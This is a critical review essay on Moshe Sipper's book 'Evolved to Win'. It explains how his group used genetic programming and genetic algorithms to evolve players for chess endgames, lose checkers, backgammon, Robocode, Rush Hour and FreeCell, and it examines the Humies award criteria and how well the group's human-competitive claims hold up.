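# Moshe Sipper's "Evolved to Win": genetic programming for game-playing programs

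## The book, its authors' method and the Humies awards

*Evolved to Win* (2011), by Moshe Sipper, is a book about evolving computer programs that play games. Sipper, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, reports several years of work with students there. They had a computer write the strategies by assembling programs at random, then repeatedly keeping the better ones as parents and mixing and altering their code to make new programs. Their main technique, genetic programming (GP), belongs to evolutionary computation, a field that grew out of efforts in the 1950s and 1960s to use selection and random variation as engineering tools. Sipper claims that the resulting strategies rival the work of human programmers, and he ends by recommending GP as a source of machine ingenuity.

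Sipper published the book through Lulu, a self-publishing service, on 28 November 2011. It is 193 pages long and free to download. In the preface, Sipper says he thought a traditional publisher would probably have taken the book, but he preferred to make it free online. The chapters draw on the group's research papers but omit many parameter settings that the papers give, so anyone who wants to repeat an experiment also needs the papers.

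The longest part of the book covers board games: chess (three chapters), backgammon, and lose checkers, a variant of American checkers in which a player wins by losing every piece or running out of legal moves. Two chapters cover simulation games, in which many players act continuously instead of taking turns. Programs control robotic tanks that fight to destruction in Robocode and drive race cars in the Robot Auto Racing Simulator. The remaining games are single-player puzzles. In Rush Hour, the player clears a path out of a packed car park for one particular car, and FreeCell is the solitaire card game that came with Microsoft Windows.

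Sipper had a different collaborator for almost every game. Ami Hauptman worked on chess, Rush Hour and FreeCell, more games than any other collaborator, and Achiya Elyasaf joined them for Rush Hour and FreeCell. Azaria and Sipper (2005) evolved the backgammon players in *GP-Gammon*. Shichel, Ziserman and Sipper evolved the tanks in *GP-Robocode*, and Yehonatan Shichel also worked on the car racing. Benbassat and Sipper evolved the lose-checkers players in *Evolving Lose-Checkers Players using Genetic Programming*.

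### What an evolved program looks like

Most of this work represents programs as trees. Terminals at the ends of the branches supply constants or facts about the game. Functions where the branches meet combine those values. The researchers choose the terminals and functions before a run starts. For lose checkers, they use twenty kinds of terminal, including the number of enemy kings, the number of moves open to the player and whether a given square is empty. They also use eleven functions, such as addition, logical AND and if-then-else. In *Evolving Game-Playing Strategies with Genetic Programming*, Sipper counts more than twenty terminals and functions in total for backgammon.

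Sipper prints a small sample tree for lose checkers. It serves as an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a number saying how good it is for the player about to move. With P for that player's piece count and K for the number of enemy kings, it works like this:

- if P < 2K, the value is 0;
- otherwise, the value is K + 3.4.

In the piece count, a king is worth 1.4 ordinary pieces ("men"), the usual ratio in American checkers. If the enemy has 3 kings, the threshold is 6, so the position scores 0 for a player with 5 men and 3 + 3.4 = 6.4 for a player with 7. Three men and two kings count as 5.8 and still score 0, while four men and two kings count as 6.8 and score 6.4.

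A person would be unlikely to write this rule, because the aim of lose checkers is to get rid of pieces and the rule sharply raises the score when the player has more of them. Sipper uses the tree only to illustrate the format, but it gives a fair idea of the rules GP works with. A rule survives if the programs that contain it score well, whether or not it makes sense to anyone.

### One generation

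A run begins with a population of random trees, usually 100 to 200 in the lose-checkers work. The computer grows each tree from the top, picking a function and then another function or a terminal for each of its inputs, until every branch ends in a terminal. Nearly all of these first programs play badly, but the differences between them are enough to start with.

Next, every program gets a fitness score, which determines how likely it is to become a parent. In lose checkers, a program earns one point for each win and half a point for each draw. Its opponents may be fixed players, other members of the population, or both.

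The lose-checkers system then selects parents by drawing two programs at random, copying the fitter one into a pool, and repeating this until the pool is as large as the population. A strong program can enter the pool several times, and a weak one can enter if it is drawn with a weaker one. Other common schemes make a program's chance of selection proportional to its fitness or rank.

Selection only copies existing programs. New ones come from subtree crossover and subtree mutation. In crossover, the computer swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. Suppose it picks the "K + 3.4" branch of the sample tree and, in the other parent, a terminal that gives the number of available moves. One child then scores a position 0 when P < 2K and by the number of available moves otherwise, which might well be a better rule. In mutation, the computer replaces a random branch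 of a single parent with a new random one.

In the textbook version of GP, each new program comes from crossover, mutation or copying. The lose-checkers system can apply both crossover and mutation to the same program, typically with a probability of 0.8 for crossover and then 0.1 or 0.2 for mutation. About half the time, it uses a one-way crossover, which copies a branch from the fitter of two programs into the other and leaves the fitter one unchanged. The new population then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. Lose-checkers runs usually lasted 100 to 200 generations.

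Randomly swapping branches could easily produce nonsense, such as adding 3.4 to "this square is empty". Most of the group's systems prevent this with strongly typed trees. Every terminal and function has a defined output type, every function also has defined input types, and crossover may exchange only branches whose output types fit their new positions. Lose checkers uses two types, numbers and true-or-false values, so the test "P < 2K" could swap places with "this square is empty" but never with a piece count.

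The computer chooses constants such as the 3.4 at random instead of calculating them from the board. In lose checkers, it draws a value between −5 and 5 when it creates a constant node, and the node keeps that value unless a special mutation redraws it. Useful constants spread because the trees that contain them win games.

A genetic algorithm (GA) runs the same cycle on strings or lists of fixed length. Sipper illustrates it with six individuals of six genes each, where a gene is black or white and fitness is the number of black ones. Crossover swaps everything to the right of a random cut, mutation flips an occasional gene, and an all-black individual appears after one generation. A list like this can hold the settings of an existing formula, whereas GP can change the formula itself. The book uses both. Its FreeCell solver came from a GA that searched for good combinations of the researchers'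 own heuristics (estimates of how far a position is from the solution).

### From a score to a move

The simplest lose-checkers players score the position each legal move leads to and choose the move with the highest score. Stronger ones look further ahead with minimax, the standard method for two-player games. The program follows all lines of play to a fixed depth and applies the evaluation function to the final positions. It then works back to the current position, taking the highest value wherever the player is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is.

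Suppose the player has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The sample tree scores the two positions that can follow A at 0 and 6.4, and the two that can follow B at 3.4 and 4.4. The opponent will presumably choose the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 3.4. The program therefore plays B, even though the highest-scoring position can only follow A.

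Alpha-beta search, which the group used, reaches the same choice with less work. If the program has already found that B is worth 3.4, it can rule out A as soon as it finds the reply worth 0, without evaluating the other reply.

Evolution supplied only part of such a player. People wrote the alpha-beta code, which uses the evolved tree to score unfinished games at the search limit. Search is powerful in its own right, and Sipper cites the games researcher Andreas Junghanns, who found that success in game programs correlates strongly with knowing how to make search work. A match therefore isolates what evolution added only if the opponent has the same search and a different evaluation function. In one of the book's chess projects, Hauptman and Sipper evolved the search procedure as well.

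### The Humies

When Sipper calls a result "human-competitive", the term has a published definition. It belongs to the Humies, annual awards for human-competitive results from evolutionary computation, which began in 2004 at the field's main conference, the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference. Until 2025 a result qualified if it met any one of eight criteria. Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners*, counted how many of the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 fell under each:

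| | Criterion | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| A | The result is a previously patented invention, improves on one, or would qualify for a patent today | 10 |
| B | It equals or betters a result that counted as new science when a peer-reviewed journal published it | 20 |
| C | It equals or betters a result in an archive kept by a recognised international panel of experts | 8 |
| D | It merits publication as a new scientific result, regardless of its mechanical origin | 29 |
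| E | It equals or betters the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have steadily improved | 25 |
| F | It equals or betters a result that counted as an achievement in its field when first discovered | 25 |
| G | It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field | 26 |
| H | It holds its own in, or wins, a regulated competition against people or human-written programs | 9 |

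Only criterion H requires a contest, and only nine winners fell under it. A result can therefore be "human-competitive" without having beaten anybody. Most often the label means that the work is comparable to published research, which is a respectable standard but differs from the everyday sense of the phrase.

The organisers have since tightened the rules. The Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2027 lists the four criteria in force since 2026: a patentable new invention; a new scientific result in a peer-reviewed journal; a solution better than the most recent human one to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty; or victory in a regulated competition. Equalling an older result no longer counts, nor does competing well without winning. The group won all its awards under the earlier, looser rules.

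Authors normally enter their own work. They submit the published paper, the letters of the criteria they claim to meet, and statements explaining why the work meets those criteria and why it deserves to win. The judges draw up a shortlist, and the finalists present their case. Under current rules, each presentation lasts ten minutes and should focus more on why the work deserves a prize than on the work itself. The rules call for an "arms length" standard, one that does not depend on the opinion of the authors or their close associates. The judges come from the same research community as the entrants. Lee Spector, who co-wrote the 2014 analysis with Sipper, has won the top prize twice and sits on the current committee. Judges must stand aside when they have close ties to a finalist.

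The entry form for the 2011 FreeCell award shows how freely entrants can interpret the criteria. In *GA-FreeCell*, Elyasaf, Hauptman and Sipper claimed criteria B, D, F, G and H. Under H, the competition criterion, they argued that their solver beat every human-designed algorithm and was faster and more successful than human players. They based this on performance figures and named no regulated contest in which the solver took part. Kannappan and colleagues credit this winner with five criteria, the same number the entrants claimed, so their counts may well reflect entrants' claims more than the judges' findings.

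The judges do turn claims down. In 2004 they accepted only six of eleven entries as human-competitive, according to the Humies records, which also give the number of entries in later years. The list of winners in the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* confirms every award that Sipper mentions in the book, and adds one from 2013:

| Year | Award | Work | Sipper's co-winners | Medals / entries that year |
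|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bronze, $500 | Chess endgames, backgammon, Robocode | Azaria, Hauptman, Shichel, Ziserman | 8 / 23 |
| 2007 | Silver, $3,000 | Search for forced checkmates in chess | Hauptman | 4 / 13 |
| 2008 | Bronze, $2,000 | Classifying defects in silicon wafers | Glazer | 3 / 8 |
| 2009 | Bronze, $1,000 | Rush Hour | Hauptman, Elyasaf, Karmon | 4 / 9 |
| 2011 | Gold, $5,000 | FreeCell | Elyasaf, Hauptman | 3 / 10 |
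| 2013 | Gold (one of two), $4,000 | FreeCell | Elyasaf, Hauptman | 3 / 14 |

Five of the six awards were for games; the 2008 bronze was for industrial work with a genetic algorithm. There were few entries each year, and about one in three won a medal during these six years. Two of the games in the book did not lead to awards. Shichel and Sipper entered the car-racing work in 2011 but won nothing, and lose checkers does not appear among the winners.

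## Matches against other programs: chess endgames, lose checkers, backgammon and Robocode

Sipper's group tested its players for chess endgames, lose checkers, backgammon and Robocode in matches against other programs. The work on chess endgames, backgammon and Robocode shared the 2005 Humies bronze. The opponents ranged from a leading chess engine to programs that scored positions at random, so a match score means little unless we know how good the opponent was.

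### Chess endgames

In *GP-EndChess*, Hauptman and Sipper evolved players for chess endgames, when few pieces remain. Both sides had the same pieces: a king plus a rook, a queen, two rooks, or a queen and a rook. Each game began from a random legal position in which no piece was under attack.

A player consists of three trees, one for positions where it is ahead in material, one for even positions and one for positions where it is behind. Hauptman and Sipper separated them because chess players handle winning and losing positions very differently. They kept the "behind" tree smaller because they thought playing for stalemate and avoiding exchanges takes less reasoning. The program looks only one move ahead, like the simplest lose-checkers players, and scores each resulting position with the appropriate tree.

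There is no minimax search, so most of the chess knowledge is in the terminals. Hauptman and Sipper developed most of these with strong players, the highest-ranked being International Master Boris Gutkin. Some terminals are simple, such as the number of legal moves for the player's king. Others require considerable analysis, such as checking whether the opponent can give checkmate on the next move. The functions are conditions, comparisons and logical operations, and contain no chess knowledge. They exclude arithmetic, which had sometimes produced huge numbers that obscured finer distinctions.

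Each player's fitness came from its games against other members of a population of 80. A win earned 1 point, a material advantage without checkmate ¾, a draw ½ and a loss nothing. Sipper, Azaria and colleagues add in *Designing an Evolutionary Strategizing Machine for Game Playing and Beyond* that each player typically met five randomly chosen peers and that the two sides played every starting position twice, swapping colours.

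Every ten generations, the researchers tested the best player against two outside programs. One was Crafty, a conventional chess engine by Robert Hyatt that came second in the 2004 World Computer Speed Chess Championship. The other was "Master", which Hauptman and Sipper wrote on the advice of the chess players, using the same terminals and functions available to evolution.

In the most demanding experiment, a single player had to handle all the endgame types. The 2005 paper and the book give different figures for its best result:

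| Opponent | Reported by | Wins | Material advantage | Draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty | Hauptman and Sipper | 2% | 4% | 72% | 0.41 |
| Crafty | Sipper | 2% | 2% | 77% | 0.42 |
| Master | Hauptman and Sipper | 6% | 2% | 68% | 0.42 |
| Master | Sipper | 6% | 4% | 80% | 0.49 |

The scores match the points system if the remaining games earned nothing. For the book's result against Crafty, 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.42, where 0.5 would be parity. Sipper reports that a player with a random evaluation function averaged 0.16 against the two opponents, so evolution closed roughly three quarters of the gap between that score and parity with Crafty. Almost all the points came from draws, which are often the natural result when material is equal, and the evolved player seems mainly to have learned to avoid losing.

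Each row gives the best tournament from the best of 20 runs, and a 50-game tournament against Crafty has a standard error of about 0.03, so some of the score is probably luck. The book's 77% is odd because it would mean 38.5 draws in 50 games.

Players that specialised in one endgame did better against Master. The best of 50 runs reached 0.63 with queen and rook on each side. Sipper concludes that the players evolved "to play as good as high-ranking humans", which goes well beyond the evidence. Beating Master shows that evolution combined these building blocks better than the researchers had managed by hand. That is a success for the method, but weak evidence of how the players would do against Gutkin.

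Crafty looks like a more independent test. Sipper gives its rating as 2,846, which is grandmaster level, but that rating is for complete games. Sipper, Azaria and colleagues also limited both sides' time per move, which presumably hurt Crafty more than it hurt an opponent that hardly searches.

Crafty's strength in these positions depends heavily on whether it had endgame tablebases, files that give the exact result of every position with a given set of pieces. The Chessprogramming Wiki lists three-, four- and five-piece tablebases among Crafty's features. Those would have covered rook against rook and queen against queen, which have four pieces including the kings. Queen and rook against queen and rook has six, so the tablebases would have helped only after a capture.

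The researchers do not mention tablebases, but an analysis in the book suggests that Crafty did not have the five-piece set. When Sipper used Crafty to analyse a game that began with six pieces, it gave an ordinary score of 6.7 to a move that captured a rook and left five. A tablebase would have given the exact distance to checkmate. The test matches could have used a different set-up, though there is no sign of one.

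Without endgame tables, Crafty could play endgames surprisingly poorly. In *Genetically Programmed Strategies For Chess Endgame* (2006), Lassabe, Sanchez and colleagues had it play king and rook against a lone king that defended perfectly. Crafty needed an average of 16 moves to give checkmate, compared with 11 for their evolved strategies and 9 for perfect play. Haworth notes in *Chess Endgame News* that Crafty with five-piece tables easily handled a classic set of endgame positions. The evolved players therefore probably drew most of their games against a good engine playing well below its best.

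### Lose checkers

The opponents in lose checkers were weaker. Benbassat and Sipper gave them alpha-beta search but had them score every undecided position at random, so they could detect a win, loss or draw only within their search depth. Six of the best evolved players, searching three plies ahead (a ply is one player's turn), scored 74% to 79% against an opponent that searched to the same depth. Only the evaluation differed, so this is good evidence that the evolved functions were useful.

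Three of the six also beat an opponent that looked eight plies ahead, scoring 72% to 76%, while the other three lost to it. These wins are less impressive than they sound, because searching deeper did not reliably help the random scorers. The three-ply version beat the four-ply version 77% of the time and the six-ply version 62%.

The advantage also disappeared when the researchers extended the evolved players' search to five plies. All six then scored between 42% and 49% against a random scorer that also searched five plies. One player scored 76% against the eight-ply opponent when it searched three plies, but only 51% when it searched five. The functions apparently suited the depth at which they had evolved. Benbassat and Sipper later evolved players at four plies that scored 58% to 65% against the five-ply random scorer (*Evolving Board-Game Players with Genetic Programming*, 2011).

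Sipper argues that any good evaluation function for lose checkers is human-competitive, because capable programmers had resorted to random scores. But he also describes other researchers' lose-checkers programs as strong, and he reports no games against them.

### Backgammon

Deep search takes a lot of computation in backgammon because there are 21 different dice rolls, each with about 20 possible moves. Azaria and Sipper therefore had their programs score only the positions they could reach immediately. Each program had one expression tree for the stage when the two sides can still hit each other's pieces and a simpler one for the race that follows.

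Azaria and Sipper tested their evolved backgammon players against Pubeval, a free evaluation function, which they date to 1993. Its creator, Gerald Tesauro, also created the much stronger TD-Gammon. At first, they also used Pubeval to assign fitness. In every generation, each of 128 players played 100 games against it, and the player's fitness was its share of the points. The best players appeared to score over 60%, but they scored below 50% in matches of 1,000 games.

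Chance would explain much of that drop. A score over 100 games has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the highest of 128 such scores is typically about 13 points above the average. So if every player in the population had a true strength of 45%, the best score would usually be about 58%. Sipper saw the same effect in 50-game tournaments, where randomly selected strategies scored over 65% and then dropped to between 40% and 45% over 1,000 games.

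Azaria and Sipper then dropped the teacher and had the players compete with each other in a knockout tournament. They paired off the 128 players for 50-game matches and gave the losers a fitness of 1/128. Next, they paired off the winners, gave the losers of that round 1/64, and continued until one champion remained with a fitness of 1. The best players from 13 of the 20 runs beat Pubeval over 1,000 games, and the top one scored 56.8%, although none had played Pubeval in training.

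Sipper argues that players adapt to a fixed opponent's habits and get stuck, because it always gives the same reply in the same situation. Opponents from an evolving population vary, so a strategy has to work against many of them to survive. This is plausible, but the knockout also changed how the games were distributed. It used 6,350 games per generation, about half as many as training against Pubeval, and gave the champion 350 of them instead of 100. The extra games made the test of the best players more reliable, which may explain part of the improvement.

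The highest score, 62.4%, came from linking 50 populations. From the tenth generation on, the populations took turns sending copies of good players to three neighbours. The best players from seven such runs scored between 59.1% and 62.4%. These runs also used fifty times as many players, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of migration from the benefit of extra computing.

For a 1,000-game match, the 95% margin of error on 62.4% is about 3 percentage points. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the researchers tested four players every five generations and kept the highest scorer. Even so, the advantage over Pubeval is too large to be luck. The best earlier result that Sipper accepts is 52.7%. He excludes a reported 59.25% because he could not obtain the paper.

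No human played the evolved backgammon programs either, so Sipper tries to infer their strength "by transitivity" from HC-Gammon, an earlier neural-network program. HC-Gammon won 40% of its games against Pubeval. Against people, it won 38% excluding abandoned games, or 58% counting them as wins. Since the evolved player did much better than HC-Gammon against Pubeval, Sipper expects it to be "a very strong player in human terms".

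We can estimate this roughly by assuming that strength multiplies the odds of winning, as common rating systems do. The evolved player won 62.4% against Pubeval and HC-Gammon won 40%, so the evolved player's odds were about 2.5 times higher. Multiplying HC-Gammon's odds against people by the same factor gives the evolved player a win rate of about 60% without the abandoned games and 78% with them.

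Çakman (2008), in *Analysing and Exploiting Transitivity to Coevolve Neural Network Backgammon Players*, gives the assumption some support. He found backgammon "highly transitive" within an evolving population, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. But people may play very differently from such programs, and HC-Gammon's 40% comes from only 200 games. More importantly, Sipper doesn't say how good its human opponents were. Winning 60% of games against casual players would make the program better than a casual player, but still far from "very strong".

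Beating Pubeval also does not imply much strength by current standards, because it is far weaker than the neural-network programs that serious players now use, such as GNU Backgammon. Sipper calls Pubeval a decent player, and says he did not test against the top commercial programs of his time because they lacked suitable interfaces.

### Robocode

In Robocode, the evolved program did compete against entries written by people. Shichel and colleagues entered the HaikuBot league, where tanks fight one-on-one and each program is limited to four lines of Java. The league counts lines by their semicolons, so a line can be any length. Sipper thinks a size limit puts GP at a disadvantage because evolved code tends to grow, but a few lines of unlimited length suit evolved expressions rather well.

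Their bot has a fixed layout. One line keeps the gun turning to the right, along with the radar mounted on it. When the radar detects an enemy, the other three lines run:

- move the tank by the value of the first evolved expression;
- turn the tank by the value of the second;
- turn the gun by the value of the third.

There is no line left for firing, so the researchers made "fire" a function that can appear anywhere in the expressions. If its input is positive, the function makes the tank shoot with that power and returns 1. Otherwise it does nothing and returns 0.

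When the researchers trained bots against one opponent, the bots always learned to beat it but usually lost to others, even weaker ones. They therefore chose three opponents from the top of the league with different styles, and each evolving bot fought three rounds against each. Fitness was the bot's score divided by the combined score of both bots, averaged over the three opponents. A small constant in the formula meant that early bots that scored nothing still had higher fitness if they conceded fewer points. Because luck can strongly affect the result of a few rounds, the researchers chose their entry by running 100 rounds between each bot in the last generation and each of 12 opponents.

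The evolved Robocode bot came third of 27 in its first tournament. On 25 June 2005 it came first of 28, ahead of 27 programs written by people. This win is the most direct evidence from the four games for Sipper's claim that evolution can rival human programmers, at least for very short programs in a small hobbyist league.

The size of the win is less clear. The league ranks bots by a rating that reflects results against randomly chosen opponents, and the evolved bot led by 185 to 169. Six other bots had higher raw scores, which add up points for survival and for damage by shells and ramming. The rating is a reasonable basis for the ranking because raw totals are hard to compare when bots face different opponents, but the ratings were very unstable. In the table Sipper and colleagues give for 1 January 2005, the same version of the evolved bot came second with a rating of 220, far behind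 AresHaiku on 543. By June, the same version of AresHaiku had fallen to 120, and the evolved bot took first place with a lower rating than it had in January. Its 16-point lead is small compared with AresHaiku's drop of more than 400. The league held a contest every week, so a single first place is weaker evidence than the evolved bot's repeated finishes near the top.

Coevolution had worked well in backgammon but failed in Robocode. Bots trained only against each other remained primitive and lost easily to human-written programs. Sipper cites Eisenstein, who had seen the same thing in separate work on Robocode and suggested that the trouble began in the first generation. A tank loses energy when it fires or hits a wall, so among random programs, one that sits still and never shoots does comparatively well. Selection then spreads idleness through the population, and the code for moving and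 firing disappears before any program can use it well.

In backgammon, players must move whenever the dice allow it and every game has a winner, so even a game between two terrible players gives a useful comparison. For Robocode, Sipper suggests a short first phase against human-written opponents, until the bots have learned to move and shoot, followed by coevolution.

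## Search effort on chess problems and puzzles: mate-in-n, Rush Hour and FreeCell

A puzzle is the same for every solver, whereas a match result depends on the opponent. For Rush Hour, FreeCell and forced checkmates in chess, Sipper's group evolved the part of the program that guides the search, then counted search nodes, the positions a program examines while looking ahead. Fewer nodes usually mean less work, but a program that calculates a lot at each node can examine fewer and still take longer.

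### Mate-in-n

In a mate-in-n problem, the player must find a first move that forces checkmate within n of the player's own moves. A mate-in-5 requires searching about ten plies ahead, and an exhaustive search would examine more than 20 billion positions. The chess engine Crafty examined about 1.6 million because it skips lines that cannot affect the result.

Hauptman and Sipper (2007), in *Evolution of an Efficient Search Algorithm for the Mate-In-N Problem in Chess*, evolved the search procedure itself. The trees in their endgame players only scored positions, but some of the functions in these trees make moves. One function tries the opponent's replies and tests whether a condition holds after every reply. Another plays a checking move, if there is one, and continues from the new position. Terminals supply facts such as whether a piece is pinned close to the enemy king. The tree therefore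 controls which moves the program explores and how deep it searches.

The evolved program still scores the position after each legal move, from −1,000 to 1,000 according to how likely it is to lead to mate, and the move with the highest score is its answer. Fitness was the sum, over five problems of each depth from 1 to 5, of:

correctness × 2ⁿ × (Crafty's nodes ÷ the program's nodes)

A program that found the right move in a mate-in-5 with half of Crafty's nodes earned 1 × 32 × 2 = 64, while one that solved a mate-in-1 with as many nodes as Crafty earned 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Early in a run, programs got partial credit for moving the right piece to the wrong square. Once the best programs solved more than 75% of the problems, only the right move earned credit.

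Hauptman and Sipper then tested the programs on ten new problems at each depth. In most of the ten best runs, the top program solved everything up to mate-in-4, and most of the mate-in-5 problems as well. The best program from more than 20 runs had these average node counts:

| Mate in | Crafty | Evolved program | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| 2 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 71% |
| 3 | 50,000 | 28,000 | 44% |
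| 4 | 138,000 | 55,000 | 60% |
| 5 | 1,600,000 | 850,000 | 47% |

Crafty presumably had to prove that the mate was forced, while the evolved program only had to give the right move the highest score. It was given positions where a mate always existed, so it could choose correctly without a proof. Hauptman and Sipper mention proof-number search, a method designed for proving forced wins, but did not test their program against it.

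The node counts may leave out some of the evolved program's work. One terminal checks whether the opponent is in checkmate or the player can give checkmate on the next turn. This can require trying each of the player's moves, and a chess position typically offers about 30. Sipper prints a handwritten mate-in-2 example that goes through the opponent's replies and calls this terminal after each one, so the terminal does the last part of the search. Hauptman and Sipper do not say whether they counted the positions examined inside it. If they did not, the 47% saving could shrink or even become a loss. They say that evolution did not solve the problems just by repeating this terminal, but they print no evolved program showing how often it was used.

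They did not compare running times, because their code was far from optimised. In the 2007 paper they nevertheless called the evolved players "both fast and accurate", a phrase Sipper dropped from the book. The experiment shows that evolution can assemble a working selective search from chess-specific parts. Whether that search would save a chess engine any time is still unknown.

### Rush Hour

The car park in Rush Hour is a 6×6 grid. Cars are two squares long, trucks are three, and each can move only forwards or backwards. The player must get the red car out.

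In *GP-Rush*, Hauptman, Elyasaf and colleagues (2009) began with iterative deepening, a search that does not judge positions. It tries every sequence of moves up to a certain length and starts again with a higher limit if none works. With a few standard improvements, it solved all 40 puzzles sold with Rush Hour. Sipper cites earlier learning programs by Baum and Durdanovic, whose best solver managed 15 of the 40 and whose attempts with GP solved none. Hauptman's group then added 200 of the hardest known 6×6 boards, and the plain search could not solve 20 of these within its limit of 1.5 million nodes.

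To guide the search, the researchers wrote three heuristics:

- an estimate of the moves needed to clear the vehicles blocking the red car, the vehicles blocking those, and so on;
- the total distance between the vehicles and their places in a guessed final layout;
- the same distance plus the number of vehicles in the way.

The search used these estimates to decide which moves to try first. The first heuristic cut the node count by 70% on some difficult boards but raised it by more than 170% on others. The researchers think the increases happened because some solutions require moves that temporarily make the blockage worse. They used GP to find rules for when to apply each heuristic.

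Each evolved individual was a policy of five if-then rules and a default. The program checked the rules in order, and the first one whose condition held determined the position's value. Conditions tested, for example, whether the last move had freed another vehicle, and values were calculated by adding or multiplying heuristics. A policy could use one heuristic early in a solution and another later, measuring progress as g ÷ (g + h), where g is the number of moves made and h is the estimated number remaining, so 15 moves with an estimated 5 to go gives 0.75. Crossover could exchange whole rules as well as branches. A policy's fitness was the average percentage of nodes it saved compared with plain search on ten training boards, with zero for any board it failed to solve.

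Because the plain search could solve over 90% of the 6×6 boards within the limit, the group also bred 15 difficult 8×8 boards. The computer randomly added, swapped and removed vehicles and favoured boards that took its own search longest. The table gives node counts as a percentage of plain search:

| Boards | Best single heuristic | Handmade policy | Evolved policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 72% | 70% | 40% |
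| 8×8 | 69% | 50% | 10% |

The handmade policy is the most useful comparison because the researchers built it from the same heuristics that evolution used. The evolved policies combined them much better, searching a little over half as many nodes as the handmade policy on the 6×6 boards and a fifth as many on the 8×8 boards.

The 6×6 result comes from test boards that were not used to calculate fitness. The 8×8 result is less reliable because it seems to include boards on which the policy had trained. Hauptman and colleagues say they set aside ten boards in each group for testing, which would leave five of the fifteen 8×8 boards for training, but they describe the 10% figure as covering all fifteen.

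When Hauptman and colleagues entered the work for the 2009 Humies, they also claimed victory over "all human players of Rush Hour on record" and a speed more than ten times that of people. They based this on the 40 standard puzzles and the five best times for each on a puzzle website:

| Solver | Average time |
|---|---|
| Top five human players | 11.03 s |
| Plain search | 3.65 s |
| Handmade policy | 2.69 s |
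| Handmade heuristics (average of three) | 1.44 s |
| Evolved policy | 1.04 s |

Most of the tenfold advantage came from using a computer at all. Plain search was three times as fast as the people, and the handmade heuristics were nearly eight times as fast. On one set of eight puzzles, the handmade heuristics were faster than the evolved policy, taking 0.35 seconds compared with 0.6. Sipper's group also drew its training boards from the collection that included the 40 puzzles.

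The human times are probably a poor measure of problem-solving. The top players averaged 2.6 seconds on the eight easiest puzzles, although even the shortest solution in the set takes eight moves. They presumably knew the solutions already, so their times measured how fast they could move the pieces.

### FreeCell

FreeCell starts with all 52 cards face up in eight columns. The player builds a pile for each suit from ace to king, using four free cells that can each hold one card. Only the last card of a column or a card in a free cell can move. It can go to its suit's pile if it is the next card needed, to an empty free cell or column, or onto a card of the opposite colour that is one rank higher. The Windows version came with 32,000 numbered deals, which the group used as its problem set.

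The methods that worked for Rush Hour failed here. Plain iterative deepening solved virtually none of the deals with two gigabytes of memory, and adding a good heuristic raised this to less than 1%. The group therefore adopted staged deepening, a search method by George Heineman:

1. Take the most promising position on a list, according to a heuristic.
2. Search ahead for positions exactly k moves later, without using the heuristic.
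3. Add these positions to the list in order of promise, and repeat.

The program also keeps a table of positions it has visited, to avoid going in circles, and empties the table when it reaches 200,000 entries. Emptying it is usually safe in FreeCell because most positions can lead to a solution in several ways and many moves are irreversible, so the search rarely has to go back.

Heineman's heuristic finds the next card that each suit needs, counts the cards lying on top of it and adds the four counts. It doubles the total if there is no free cell or empty column. Elyasaf and colleagues kept his search method but replaced this heuristic with a weighted sum of nine:

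H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₉h₉

One of the nine was Heineman's own. The others were simple measures such as the number of cards not yet on the suit piles. Each individual in the GA was a list of nine weights between 0 and 1.

Fitness again measured the nodes saved, this time compared with Heineman's heuristic. The researchers first tested each solver on ten random deals, but the scores fluctuated too much for the solvers to improve. They then tried a form of coevolution devised by Danny Hillis, in which solvers evolve alongside the problems. When the problems were single deals, the solvers either failed to improve or became good at certain deals and failed on others, so the researchers evolved sets of six deals instead. Each solver attempted two sets. A set became fitter when the solvers needed more nodes to solve it, and sets they had mastered tended to die out. The sets evolved only once every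 five solver generations, to give the solvers time to adapt.

Elyasaf, Hauptman and Sipper (2012), in *Evolutionary Design of FreeCell Solvers*, later replaced the single weighted sum with a policy of five rules and a default, each with its own nine weights. They also tried ordinary GP trees, which did worse than Heineman's heuristic in every experiment. The choice of training deals mattered just as much. Policies trained on steadily harder deals lost the ability to solve earlier ones, and the best solved only 18,470 of the 32,000. With coevolving sets of deals, the best policy solved 31,888.

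| | Heineman's heuristic | GA-FreeCell (2011) | Policy-FreeCell (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals solved | 30,859 | 31,475 | 31,888 |
| Average nodes, solved deals only | 1,780,216 | 230,345 | 385,568 |
| Average nodes, counting each failure as 1 billion | 75,713,179 | 16,626,567 | 3,977,932 |
| Average time, solved deals only | 44.45 s | 2.95 s | 2.61 s |

GA-FreeCell cut failures from 1,141 to 525. It reduced search nodes by 87% excluding unsolved deals, and by 78% including the penalty for failure.

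Leaving unsolved deals out of the average can make a weak solver look better, because it removes the deals that solver found hardest. In the 2012 experiments, a GA solver trained on steadily harder deals solved only 17,748 deals but averaged 182,132 nodes on them, fewer than GA-FreeCell. GA-FreeCell solved more deals than Heineman's heuristic, so the bias probably works against it in that comparison, and the 87% reduction looks sound.

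The 78% figure is harder to accept. It depends mostly on the penalty for failures. GA-FreeCell's 525 failures, counted as a billion nodes each, contribute 16.4 million of its average of 16.6 million. By the same calculation, 1,141 failures should give Heineman's heuristic an average of about 37 million, but the published figure is twice that. An average that high would require about 2,370 failures, as would the penalised averages for time and solution length. Perhaps the researchers penalised deals that took Heineman's heuristic more than two minutes but still counted them as solved elsewhere. With 1,141 failures, the saving would be about 56%.

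### FreeCell against people and other programs

In their 2011 Humies entry, Elyasaf and colleagues claimed that GA-FreeCell beat all human players on record and needed less search and time on the hardest known deals than "any other published, unpublished, or breathing method".

The group compared GA-FreeCell's win rate of 98.36% with those of the 76 players on a FreeCell website who had played more than 30,000 games. The awards entry's "top human player", with 97.61%, was the one who had played the most games. When the researchers sorted the players by win rate instead, GA-FreeCell came ninth. Their own paper therefore contradicts the claim that it beat everyone, at least by win rate.

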